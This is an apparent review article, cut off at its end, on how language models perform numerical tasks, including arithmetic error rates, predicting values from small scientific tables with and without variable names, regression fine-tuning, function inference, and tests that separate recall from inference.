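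Some reference answers are also open to dispute. One question describes seven lights connected in parallel with "a current of 5 mA", without saying whether this is the total current or the current through each light. Claude assumed it was the current through each light and was marked wrong. Another asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy, which a rule of thumb can only estimate.

Even so, many errors were real, with calculation slips making up 33.4% of the total, wrong formulas 13.4% and wrong assumptions 11.8%. When ChatGPT-5 worked out the odds of matching five balls in a lottery, it calculated 2,265,690,666 possible draws instead of 218,618,940, about ten times too many. The models answered between 61 and 81% of the 31 statistics and probability questions correctly, but between 27 and 44% of the 128 physics questions.

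The models tended to fail on the same questions, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. Herambourg and colleagues correlated the right and wrong answers of pairs of models and found coefficients from 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 would mean unrelated failures and 1 identical ones.

### Leading and trailing digits

All these scores count every wrong answer equally, but to a scientist it matters which digit is wrong. An error of one in the first digit changes a number by 10 to 100%, an error of one in the second digit changes it by 1 to 10%, and each further place makes the effect ten times smaller. The chemist's five readings sum to 247.7. If a model writes 247.8, the mean rises from 49.54 to 49.56, which is less than the uncertainty of the readings. If it writes 347.7, the mean rises to 69.54.

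Errors can affect any digit of a number. Close carries can occur in any column, and the 2025 models that Bie and colleagues tested tended to be more accurate in the last few digits than elsewhere. A misalignment is worse because it corrupts most of the digits and can change the size of the answer.

Ni's results suggest that wrong answers on long numbers are not usually near misses. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 40.2% of the time but got 65.2% of the digits right. If exact answers count as fully right, its wrong answers had about 42% of their digits right. The same calculation gives 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures do not show which digits were right, so some wrong answers may still have had the correct size.

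Small models multiplying shorter numbers came closer to the correct answer. In the test by Bolton and colleagues, 64% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% of those in the hundred-thousands column, the two highest columns, were off by exactly one. The model's reported average error was only 1.1%, but that average includes a few cases where a leading digit was wrong.

Ni notes that when the answer to a subtraction is negative, models often give the right digits but omit the minus sign. In a data analysis, this could make a falling trend look like a rising one, and a check on the size of the answer would not catch it.

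Errors in trailing digits can also matter when the next step subtracts two nearly equal numbers, as one common way of computing a variance does. For the readings 100.1, 100.2 and 100.3, the mean of the squares is 10,040.0467 and the square of the mean is 10,040.04, so the variance is 0.0067. If a model writes 10,040.1467 for the mean of the squares, its error is only 0.001%, but the variance comes out 16 times too large. Other formulas avoid this subtraction, so they are a better choice for anyone relying on a model's written arithmetic.

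### Errors over many steps

A mean of 1,000 readings takes 999 additions and one division. Suppose again that a model gets one operation in a thousand wrong, with independent errors. The chance that the whole calculation is exact is then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that makes one error on average in a long calculation has about a 37% chance of getting an exact answer. To have a 95% chance over 1,000 steps, it would have to make fewer than one error in about 19,500 operations.

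Bie and colleagues' findings make it reasonable to assume that errors are independent for close carries, but this may not be true elsewhere. If a model's errors cluster in certain kinds of numbers, most datasets will have fewer errors than the formula predicts and some will have many more.

Mohsenvand's results give a rough error rate for newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on 20 sums of 300 digits and 20 of 1,000 digits, which contain 26,000 columns in total. If each wrong answer came from one faulty column, the model makes about one error per 8,700 columns. Adding up 1,000 three-digit readings takes at least 3,000 columns, so the total would be exact about 71% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon made 13 errors on the same sums, so its total would be exact about 22% of the time. Both models may do better than this on short readings, because a model is less likely to lose its place in a three-digit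 number than in a thousand-digit one.

Existing tests are too small to show whether a model is reliable enough for long calculations. A model that solves all 220 problems in a test correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 1.4% per problem, at the 95% confidence level. To show that a model makes fewer than one error in 19,500 operations, a tester would need to see it complete about 58,000 in a row without a mistake.

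## Predicting measurements from small tables

Scientists often want a number they can't calculate exactly, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run yet. They usually fit a statistical model to a table of past results. With a language model, they can instead put those results in a prompt as in-context examples and ask for the missing number, without writing code or training a model.

Suppose the chemist now dissolves the salt in water mixed with ethanol and has three readings (the one with ethanol is made up). A prompt with variable names might look like this:

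```
Predict the dissolved salt (g per 100 g of solvent).

Temperature (°C): 20, Ethanol in solvent (%): 0
Dissolved salt: 31.6
Temperature (°C): 40, Ethanol in solvent (%): 0
Dissolved salt: 63.9
Temperature (°C): 20, Ethanol in solvent (%): 20
Dissolved salt: 14.0

New row: Temperature (°C): 40, Ethanol in solvent (%): 20
Reply with one number.
```

The same prompt without names contains only the figures:

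```
Predict the target.

20, 0
Target: 31.6
40, 0
Target: 63.9
20, 20
Target: 14.0

New row: 40, 20
Reply with one number.
```

Three rows are not enough to determine the answer. If the second column subtracts a fixed amount, 17.6, the prediction is 46.3. If it reduces the value by a fixed proportion, the prediction is 28.3. A chemist who reads the first prompt would probably expect ethanol to cut solubility by a similar proportion at both temperatures. The second prompt gives no reason to prefer either answer.

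### Five models on twenty tables

In November 2026, Ma and colleagues published a test of five language models on 20 tables from nine scientific fields. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and two had downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). They had to predict outcomes such as the shear force on a structure, the amount of hydrogen that graphite absorbs and the width of teeth. The tables have 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 input columns. For each table, the researchers drew between 5 and 100 rows as examples and about 50 others to predict, and repeated this with five random draws. Each model received one new row at a time and returned one number, with extended reasoning and tools switched off.

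A model might do well because a table was in its training data. Six of the tables came out after the training cutoffs of all five models, and another eleven had never been public, which leaves three published tables that could have been in the training data. But three of the six new tables record bike and bus trips in June 2026, for services that have published such data for years, so a model could have learned roughly how busy those services usually are.

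The language models competed with seven conventional methods, and the strongest three were TabPFN, XGBoost and random forests. TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained on synthetic tables, so that it predicts from a new table without adjusting its weights. It is the closest relative of a language model in this contest, but it makes no use of what the columns mean. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Ma and colleagues tuned both tree methods separately for each set of examples. The median R² across the 20 tables was:

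| Method | 5 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | −0.07 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression | −2.64 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

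With five examples, the conventional methods did no better than guessing the mean, while the three best language models explained over 40% of the variation. The language models as a group did better on 19 of the 20 tables. With 100 examples, each group did better on ten tables. On the six new tables, R² at 100 examples ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 for the language models and from 0.83 to 0.85 for the three strongest conventional methods, so memorised tables do not explain the result.

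With five examples, the language models' errors added up to about 32% of the total of the measured values, compared with 45% for the three conventional methods. Predictions this accurate can help choose the next experiment but can't replace it. With 100 examples, the conventional methods were more accurate, with errors of 10.9% compared with 12.6% for the language models.

### What the names contribute

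The chemist's two prompts differ only in their words, and Ma and colleagues ran the same comparison on all 20 tables. With names and no examples, the median R² was −0.34. The predictions were not just on the wrong scale. Even after the best possible rescaling, they would have explained only about 11% of the variation. Names become useful once a few rows show the scale:

| Examples | Language models with names | Language models without names | TabPFN |
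|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The language-model columns pool results from the five models. Without names, the models kept pace with TabPFN up to ten examples and fell behind from 25 onwards. So they can infer a relationship from the numbers alone, but a specialised network does it better with a moderate amount of data.

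To find out why names help, the researchers changed them in three ways and measured the gain over the anonymised prompt, always with five examples:

| Prompt | Gain in median R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | +0.234 |
| Correct names on the wrong columns | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

The rescaled version multiplied or divided every column by its own hidden factor of between 5 and about 32, so a temperature of 20 might become 300. The model could no longer use its knowledge of typical temperatures, but it could still use the fact that warm water dissolves more salt. About two thirds of the gain from names remained, so names indicate not only which values are plausible but also which column affects the outcome and in what direction.

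Shuffling the names left only a small gain, which came almost entirely from the outcome's name, since that stayed correct. Names from an unrelated field gave no detectable benefit, which rules out the possibility that technical words improve predictions regardless of their meaning. Telling the models to use the names' meanings also made almost no difference.

Comparing true names with altered ones can mislead without a baseline that has no names. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) revisits published results for TabLLM, an earlier system that trains a language model on tables written out as text. On a credit-risk table, TabLLM scored 0.09 higher with the true names than with altered ones, but 0.13 lower than with the values alone. True names can therefore score higher than false ones without improving predictions. The comparison with values alone is rough, because that prompt also dropped the surrounding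 sentences. Ma and colleagues' results don't have the baseline problem, because true names beat anonymised data by a wide margin.

However, the anonymised prompts still gave away some of what the data meant, because nine of the tables contain words such as "male" or "female" and the prompts kept them. In a separate test on these nine tables, the researchers replaced the words with codes. Restoring the column names then raised R² by 0.27, and restoring the words raised it by another 0.21. The figures above therefore overstate what the models can do with numbers alone, at least on these tables.

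The models' written reasoning fits this account. Ma and colleagues reran the five-example task with a modest reasoning budget and counted technical terms that were not in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 1 per reply without names and 13 with them. For soil strength, the reasoning included the cone factor, a constant that engineers use to interpret soil tests. But the reasoning did not make the predictions more accurate, improving R² in 49 of 100 pairings of model and table with names and in 46 without. Written reasoning helps a model carry out a long calculation, but this task had no agreed calculation. Using reasoning also cost about seven times as much.

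### When the examples contradict the names

In Ma and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, names supply a prior and examples supply the likelihood. Real tables can't test this well because their names and examples support the same predictions, so the researchers built 25 tasks from textbook formulas, where they could make the two conflict.

One task concerns how far a beam bends under a load:

deflection = *C* / (width × depth³)

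In every example the width equalled the depth, so the rows fitted the formula equally well whichever column was which. Only the names could show which input has the larger effect. The new rows had unequal inputs. A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep should bend a quarter as much as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. A relation score measured which version the model followed:

*T* = log(*ŷ*(*u*, *v*) / *ŷ*(*v*, *u*)) / log(*f*(*u*, *v*) / *f*(*v*, *u*))

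Here *ŷ* is the model's prediction, *f* is the true formula, and *u* and *v* are the two input values. A model scores 1 if it predicts the correct ratio of one to four, 0 if it predicts equal bending, and −1 if it swaps width and depth.

With neutral labels, the median score was 0 for every type of formula. With the correct names, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, and when the researchers swapped the names, it was negative in all 25 tasks. The models were evidently using knowledge that was not in the rows.

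The researchers then replaced some of the five examples with rows from the swapped formula, which contradicted the names. Without names, five such rows moved the median score from 0 to −0.86. With names, the score started at 0.89 and fell only to −0.24. They summed up the pull of the names as a prior weight:

prior weight = (*T* with names − *T* without) / (1 − *T* without)

For five contradicting rows this gives (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about 0.33, so the names still had about a third of their full effect when every example contradicted them. The average over one to five contradicting rows was 0.43, and it varied greatly between models.

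Ma and colleagues also fitted a simple Bayesian observer to prompts with 20 examples. The observer starts with a probability *p* that the names are right, and each contradicting row divides the odds by a factor *r*. After *k* such rows, the odds in favour of the names are

odds = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *r*ᵏ

| Model | Prior weight, five examples | *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
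| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the odds start at 11.5 to 1 and fall to even after about six contradicting rows. They reach even after about three rows for GPT-5.2 and about seven for Claude Opus 4.5.

The observer describes four of the models fairly well. When the researchers fitted it only to prompts with up to five contradicting rows, its forecasts for 8, 12, 16 and 20 rows correlated with the observed prior weights at 0.87 or higher. This is a mild test, because each correlation uses only four points on a declining curve. DeepSeek-V3.2's reliance on the names fell faster than the observer predicted.

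Even where the description fits, the updating is slow. The contradicting rows followed the swapped formula exactly, with no measurement noise, so one row would have settled the question for a reasoner who knew that one of the two formulas had to be right. Updating by a factor of 1.5 per row is closer to how someone treats an odd reading that may be a mistake. This caution is sensible with real instruments, but it can also lead to a missed discovery. For soil strength, the median prediction followed the names even when all five rows contradicted them.

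A chemist with an unusual sample can run the prompt twice, once with names and once without. If the two predictions differ widely, the first depends heavily on the names, and the chemist has to decide whether the sample is ordinary enough for textbook knowledge to apply.

### Tables on which models fail

Other researchers have found language models to be poor at this task. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables with known categories, such as whether a patient has Parkinson's disease, and asked it to classify new rows without tools. Its mean score was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common category and 1 matches the best conventional method. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which makes a model designed for tables, but the experiments are careful and rule out several simple explanations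 for the low score.

One of Garnelo and Czarnecki's checks showed that Claude had memorised some of their 19 tables. They removed every row of one category from the prompt and asked the model to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give a label it has never seen, so all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing label almost perfectly for two famous tables, on iris flowers and breast cancer, and often for two others. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped those four tables and four more on which no method learned anything, which left 11.

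They then tested what might be going wrong:

- **Reading the table:** They hid the answer in one of up to 60 columns. Claude found and copied it nearly every time.
- **Long decimals:** Rounding the values to one decimal place made no difference.
- **Overlapping categories:** Moving the categories apart until a straight boundary could separate them rescued the conventional methods, but Claude barely improved.
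- **Too many rows to classify:** Splitting the new rows into halves or quarters, with a separate request for each, left the score almost unchanged (0.41 in both cases).

The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, varying the number of mixtures from one to the original number of columns. More mixtures preserve more of the information, and the eight conventional methods held steady or improved as mixtures were added, but Claude got worse. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most tables than guessing the most common category.

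On tables with two columns, Claude's classifications matched those of a Gaussian process, a method that relies on nearby examples, at 91.6% of points. Copying the single nearest example matched Claude almost as often. So with few columns, Claude seems to predict by looking for similar rows, which is a reasonable method. On wider tables, none of 252 versions of conventional methods agreed with Claude more than 64.8% of the time, and how it classifies these tables is unknown. Its own explanations are little help, because the rule it described did not match the data in 14 of 20 two-column tasks.

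An earlier comparison found trouble with numerical outcomes. Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, tested six models on small tables. The models did respectably at sorting rows into categories. Predicting numbers was much harder, as R² on two tables shows:

| Method | Servo motors (4 columns) | Diabetes progression (10 columns) |
|---|---|---|
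| TabPFN | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | no result |
| GPT-5 | −0.21 | no result |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.00 | −1.41 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no result on either table. Only GPT-5 Thinking beat linear regression, and only on the servo table. The comparison on a third table is unusable because the published scores for the conventional methods are identical to those for the servo table, which must be a copying error.

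Pavlidis and colleagues do not say whether the models could run code. If GPT-5 Thinking could, its servo result of 0.89 might come from a conventional method that it ran itself.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies set up the task very differently.

| | Ma and colleagues | Garnelo and Czarnecki | Pavlidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Number | Category | Number (the two tables above) |
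| Columns | 4 to 30, median 8 | 4 to 60, median 22 | 4 and 10 |
| Example rows | 5 to 100 | 120 to 552 | Probably about 130 and 350 |
| Variable names | Yes | Column numbers only | Yes, but with standardised values |
| Rows predicted per reply | 1 | 30 to 138 | Not reported |

The age of the models explains little of the difference between these results. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly when Garnelo and Czarnecki tested it, but its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was one of the best in Ma and colleagues' test. Age may have affected the 2025 comparison, which used older models.

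Weak baselines are not the reason either, since Ma and colleagues compared their models with TabPFN and tuned tree methods. But losing to linear regression is worse on some tables than on others. On their tables, linear regression scored 0.54 with 100 rows, while TabPFN scored 0.91. On the diabetes table, linear regression scored 0.45 and TabPFN 0.51, so linear regression was already close to the best achievable score.

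The number of rows explains part of the disagreement. Conventional methods improve faster as rows are added, and by 100 rows the language models' lead was gone. Garnelo and Czarnecki supplied at least 120 rows for each of their eleven tables, which is past the point where language models have an advantage. But the number of rows can't explain an R² of −1.41, because extra rows should not make predictions worse than guessing the mean.

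Column names account for another part of the difference. Garnelo and Czarnecki labelled the columns 0, 1, 2 and so on, which makes their test a version of Ma and colleagues' anonymised condition. In that condition, too, the models lost to TabPFN from 25 rows onwards. Pavlidis and colleagues kept the names but standardised the values, subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This alters the values more than the rescaling that removed about a third of the benefit for Ma and colleagues' models, since an age can become −0.3.

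Names have less effect as tables grow. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), a language model uses software tools to build a predictive model instead of predicting directly. With 250 rows, hiding the names raised the error rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points across eight tables, but on one of them, about colleges, it lowered the rate from 19.0% to 16.8%.

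None of this explains a collapse to guesswork. Without column names, Ma and colleagues' models still reached a median R² of 0.83 with 100 rows, far ahead of linear regression. Two differences could explain the rest. One is the number of columns, for which Garnelo and Czarnecki have direct evidence. Ma and colleagues had only three tables with 30 columns, and the column names were technical molecular descriptors that conveyed little. The models did not collapse on these tables, and with 100 rows their R² came within 0.07 of the conventional methods'. But two of the three tables are an easy test, because the same compounds appeared in both the examples and the new rows, so a model could do well by finding the matching compound. On the third, the formation energies of hydrocarbons, the language models trailed the conventional methods at both 5 and 100 rows.

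The other difference is how much the model had to do in one reply. Ma and colleagues asked for a single number each time. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked for 30 to 138 labels and stopped any request that took longer than 60 seconds. Their smaller batches did no better, but even those had about 8 to 35 rows. Nobody has yet tried to separate these explanations by restoring the names in the same wide tables and asking for one row at a time.

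For now, the case for using a language model is strongest when a table has fewer than about 25 rows, few columns, and names that an expert would recognise. With more data, TabPFN does as well or better, and its predictions do not depend on the wording of a prompt.

Language models are also expensive to use on larger tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate about eight tokens per value, so a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens. That is more than current Claude models can accept, and it would cost about $80 per attempt at the price Garnelo and Czarnecki paid.

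### Training a model to predict numbers

The models in these studies had no training on the task itself. Ordinary fine-tuning would provide it, but like pretraining, it ignores how far a predicted number is from the correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that depends on the numerical values. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

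The obvious reward is the negative squared error of each answer. But under this reward the best policy is to give the same answer every time, so the spread of the answers stops indicating how uncertain the prediction is. Park and colleagues score the whole set of answers together. For *K* predictions *p*₁ to *p*_K and a true value *y*, the score is

score = −(1/*K*) Σ |*pₖ* − *y*| + (1/(2*K*²)) Σ Σ |*pₖ* − *pₗ*|

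where the double sum covers every pair of predictions. The first term rewards predictions close to the truth, and the second offsets part of the penalty for spread. This is the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for probabilistic forecasts, with its sign reversed. Each prediction's reward is the amount by which the score would drop if that prediction were missing.

Park and colleagues give an example in which the true value is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8. The score for all three predictions is −2 + 1.11 = −0.89. Without the 8, it is −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, so the 8 contributes 0.36.

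| Prediction | Reward from squared error | Reward from the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

Suppose the true value is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8. Squared error treats 8 as the worst answer. The new method rewards 8 as much as 4, because 8 is the only prediction above the true value. Including 8 also brings the average of the three predictions to 5, which helps in practice because the model's final prediction is the average of 32 answers.

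They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the running time and memory use of computer code, and three properties of molecules written as text. For the molecules, the typical errors (root mean squared error, where lower is better) were:

| Method | Solubility in water | Hydration energy | Fat solubility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 50 examples in the prompt | 2.13 | 4.37 | 1.28 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.88 | 2.76 | 0.82 |
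| Squared-error reward | 0.88 | 2.56 | 0.82 |
| Reward from the whole set | 0.87 | 2.36 | 0.78 |
| Uni-Mol, a specialised 3D model | 0.79 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from training of any kind, and the new reward adds a smaller gain. For water solubility, that gain over ordinary fine-tuning could be due to chance. The specialised model, which uses the molecule's three-dimensional shape, beat every version of the language model.

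The new method's stronger benefit is better uncertainty estimates. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. After a standard correction applied to every method, the new method's intervals missed that target by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward. Such an interval could help a chemist decide whether to repeat a measurement, because it shows how far to trust the prediction, which a single number does not.

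Park and colleagues worked with code and molecules written as text. They say that Gaussian processes, boosted trees and similar methods are often cheaper, easier to train and "better suited" to inputs that are already structured numbers. They see the language model's advantage in mixed inputs, such as a written protocol alongside code, which would otherwise need numerical features designed by hand. Training the language model also takes far more data than a small table provides. The code tasks used about 6,000 examples each, and every training run took four high-end graphics processors one to two days.

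## Inferring unknown functions from numbers alone

Variable names account for much of a language model's success on small tables, so a test of what it can infer from numbers has to leave them out. The simplest test gives the model some points from an unknown curve, surface or series and asks for the value at a new point. But a model can recognise some curves from their values alone. For example, the values 0, 0.7071, 1, 0.7071 and 0, at equal steps from 0 to 1, trace half a sine wave, and a model that recognises this can supply any further value from memory. A good answer may therefore come from recall rather than inference, and recall would not work on a curve nobody has published.

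### Forecasting from strings of digits

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, wrote a series out as digits and let the model continue the text, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs* (2024), which adopts their recipe, shows how the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes

`1 2, 1 2 3, 1 2 3 0, 1 2 3 0 0`

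Gruver and colleagues prompt language models to forecast time series by keeping two decimal places, dropping the decimal points to save tokens, and putting spaces between digits so that the tokenizer cannot group them. With these prompts, GPT-3 and Llama 2 forecast about as well as models built for time series and trained on the data in question, and sometimes better. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the language models' preference for simple and repetitive continuations, which suits series with seasonal patterns and trends. GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-3, which they attribute to the way it splits numbers into tokens and to its poor uncertainty estimates.

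Requeima and colleagues extended the idea from regular series to points in any order and with several inputs. They compared the results with those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting an unknown curve. It starts from an assumption, called the kernel, about how closely outputs agree at neighbouring inputs, and returns an estimate and an uncertainty range at every new input. Across twelve functions with known formulas, the open model Mixtral 8×7B matched or beat the Gaussian process's average error on eight and gave the true values a higher probability on ten.

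Mixtral's largest relative gains over the Gaussian process included the straight line (an average error of 0.05, against 0.11) and the exponential (0.08 against 0.32). The Gaussian process had a lower error on the sigmoid (0.37 against 0.51). Lines and exponentials are among the curves that textbooks describe most often, and the Gaussian process's kernel suits them badly because its predictions return to the average far from the data. The result shows that a language model can fit curves respectably, but it may do so by recalling familiar ones.

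### Random functions

A random function has no formula to remember. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, generated theirs from Gaussian processes, which can produce curves as well as fit them. They used two kernels, one for jagged curves and one for smooth curves:

jagged: *k* = σ² · e^(−δ/ℓ)

smooth: *k* = σ² · e^(−δ²/2ℓ)

Here δ is the distance between two inputs, σ² is the variance of the function, and ℓ is the length scale, which controls how far the correlation between outputs extends. With ℓ = 1, the outputs for two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.905 on a jagged curve and 0.995 on a smooth one.

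Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, received up to 49 noisy points and predicted one more. With more examples, their errors generally approached those of a Gaussian process fitted to the same points. The errors stayed well below the expected error of copying the output of the nearest example. The two larger models performed about equally well, and better than the smallest. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply look up earlier examples.

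The comparison with the copying rule is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for the functions and the same for the noise. If the gap between a prediction and a measurement is normally distributed with variance *V*, the expected absolute error is √(2*V*/π), which gives:

| Strategy | *V* | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the function exactly | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Always answering 0, the average of all such functions | 0.002 | 0.036 |
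| Copying the nearest example, when it has the same input | 0.002 | 0.036 |

Copying does badly because it adds the example's noise to the noise in the new measurement. With these settings, a model that always answered 0 would do at least as well as the copying rule. The steady approach towards the Gaussian process is better evidence of learning, since always answering 0 would produce a flat line. Yet the errors were about as low for functions of four inputs as for functions of one, which Akata and colleagues find impressive. This could also mean that noise makes up most of the measured error, because 49 points cover a line densely but a four-dimensional space hardly at all.

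They also looked for the kernel that made the models' predictions most probable, to infer what kind of curve the models assume. For functions of one input, it was the jagged kernel, whichever kernel had generated the data, whereas people tend to expect smooth curves. But the method favours jagged kernels, because they give some probability to a wider range of predictions. It even picked a jagged kernel for a Gaussian process that assumed smooth curves. After a correction for this bias, smooth kernels fitted some of the models' predictions better, but the preference for short length scales remained.

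Further training on smooth functions brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors closer to the Gaussian process's. Training it to reproduce the right answers made its predictions on jagged functions less probable. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for small errors, improved the fit to both smooth and jagged functions. A scientist whose data come from one type of instrument could in principle use such training to adjust which functions a model treats as likely.

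### Two points and a default curve

With few data points, a model's prior assumptions affect its predictions more than the data do. For example, a straight line through only the chemist's readings at 20 and 40 °C reaches 96.2 at 60 °C, and an exponential through the same readings reaches 129.2.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave GPT-4o two points from a curve that was either a Gaussian bell or an S-shaped logistic. They asked for values at many other inputs, each in a separate request and without written reasoning. The separate answers formed coherent curves, so the model must have been using a default shape to make up for the missing information. Its bell curves rarely rose above 1, and it often placed the two points on opposite sides of the peak when both could have been on the same side.

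Words in the prompt changed the models' default. Across several models, naming the correct family of functions improved the fit, and naming a wrong one made it worse. Variable names have a similar effect with tables. Telling the models only that the function was nonlinear hardly helped.

The models' uncertainty also poorly matched the ambiguity in the data. Lei and Cooper generated many curves that passed through the given points and measured how much the curves differed at each input. A model should be least certain where the curves differ most, but with a neutral prompt, the correlation between its uncertainty and these differences was often weak or even negative. The correlation improved when the prompt included a warning that the points did not determine a unique function, provided the model answered one input at a time. When it answered a whole list in one reply, the warning had much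 less effect, and the answers agreed less well with the given points. This qualifies Requeima and colleagues' finding that their models did better when each answer could build on the previous ones.

Adding a point can only rule out curves, so uncertainty should never rise as consistent evidence accumulates. The models' confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to the digits they generated, first fell and then recovered. It also depended on the order of the points, whereas a Gaussian process reaches the same final state in any order. A chemist may therefore get a different answer by entering the same readings in reverse order.

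The default curves in Lei and Cooper's study look neat, while those in Akata and colleagues' study look jagged. The two findings need not conflict, because the first comes from a handful of exact points and the second from dozens of noisy ones, and the test for jaggedness has the bias described above. In both studies, the models give the data less weight than a statistician would. *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, by Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues, similarly concludes from a Bayesian analysis that models are relatively weak at finding patterns in raw data and much better at using prior knowledge of the domain.

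Better-chosen data points help language models infer unknown functions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested whether models could work out the hidden rules of three kinds of black box. Models that were only given observations did worse than Bayesian inference. They proposed overcomplicated rules, or overlooked some observations and overgeneralized. Letting the models choose their own experiments reduced both faults.

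### Answers too accurate for the data

An answer that could not have come from the data is a direct sign of recall. For the five sine values at the start of this section, the trapezium rule, which joins the points with straight lines, estimates the area under the curve as 0.6036. Simpson's rule, which joins them with parabolas, gives 0.6381. The exact area is 2/π, or 0.6366. A model that answered 0.63662 would almost certainly have recognised the curve.

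*Reasoning or Recall?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes a search for answers like this. The researchers gave four models tables of values from standard test functions, without the formulas, and set three tasks:

- **Surrogate modelling:** predict the function at new inputs, using data of more than one level of accuracy, as when an engineer has many cheap simulations and a few expensive ones.
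- **Integration:** estimate the area or volume under the function.
- **Optimisation:** find the input where the function is lowest.

The prompts told the models not to guess the function and not to run code. Each model chose a method from a list and then gave its answer, which counted as correct if it fell within a set tolerance.

Accuracy and confidence both rose with the number of samples, as they should if the models were using the data. But the models often chose the same method for a task regardless of the points, so the numbers probably had little influence on the choice. Some answers also matched the true values to several decimal places, which no method could achieve by interpolating so few samples. These matches stopped when the researchers tested a new function they had written themselves, which could not have been in any training text.

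This is good evidence that some of the earlier accuracy was recall, and that telling a model not to guess the function does not prevent it. One control function cannot show how much was recall, since a new function may also differ in difficulty. Testing a model on a newly invented function is still an easy precaution against recall.

### Searching for the best input

Hu and colleagues looked for recall in a longer task. A model proposes inputs, receives the function's values, and tries to find the highest one within a budget. The score is the regret, the gap between the best possible value and the best one the model found:

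regret = *f*(*h*\*) − max *f*(*hᵢ*)

Here *h*\* is the best input and the *hᵢ* are the inputs the model tried. A regret of 0 means the model found the optimum.

The researchers used five standard test functions with two to six input variables, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 could make up to 120 evaluations and proposed one, two or four points at a time. The main comparison was with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and then tries the point with the largest expected improvement. Expected improvement is the average of max(*f*(*h*) − best so far, 0) over the fitted process's predicted distribution for *f*(*h*).

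Hu and colleagues ran every function both plain and in disguise. The disguise has four steps:

1. Raise each input to its own random power between 0.5 and 2, which stretches some regions and squeezes others.
2. Flip each input with a probability of one half, so that *h* becomes 1 − *h*.
3. Shuffle the order of the inputs.
4. Multiply the output by a random factor between 1/3 and 3, and add a random constant between −10 and 10.

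Two of the functions, Ackley and Rastrigin, have their optimum at the exact centre. A model that recognises either one can propose 0.5 for all five inputs and finish. After the disguise, the best value for each input lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the model has to search for it. Average regrets over five runs were:

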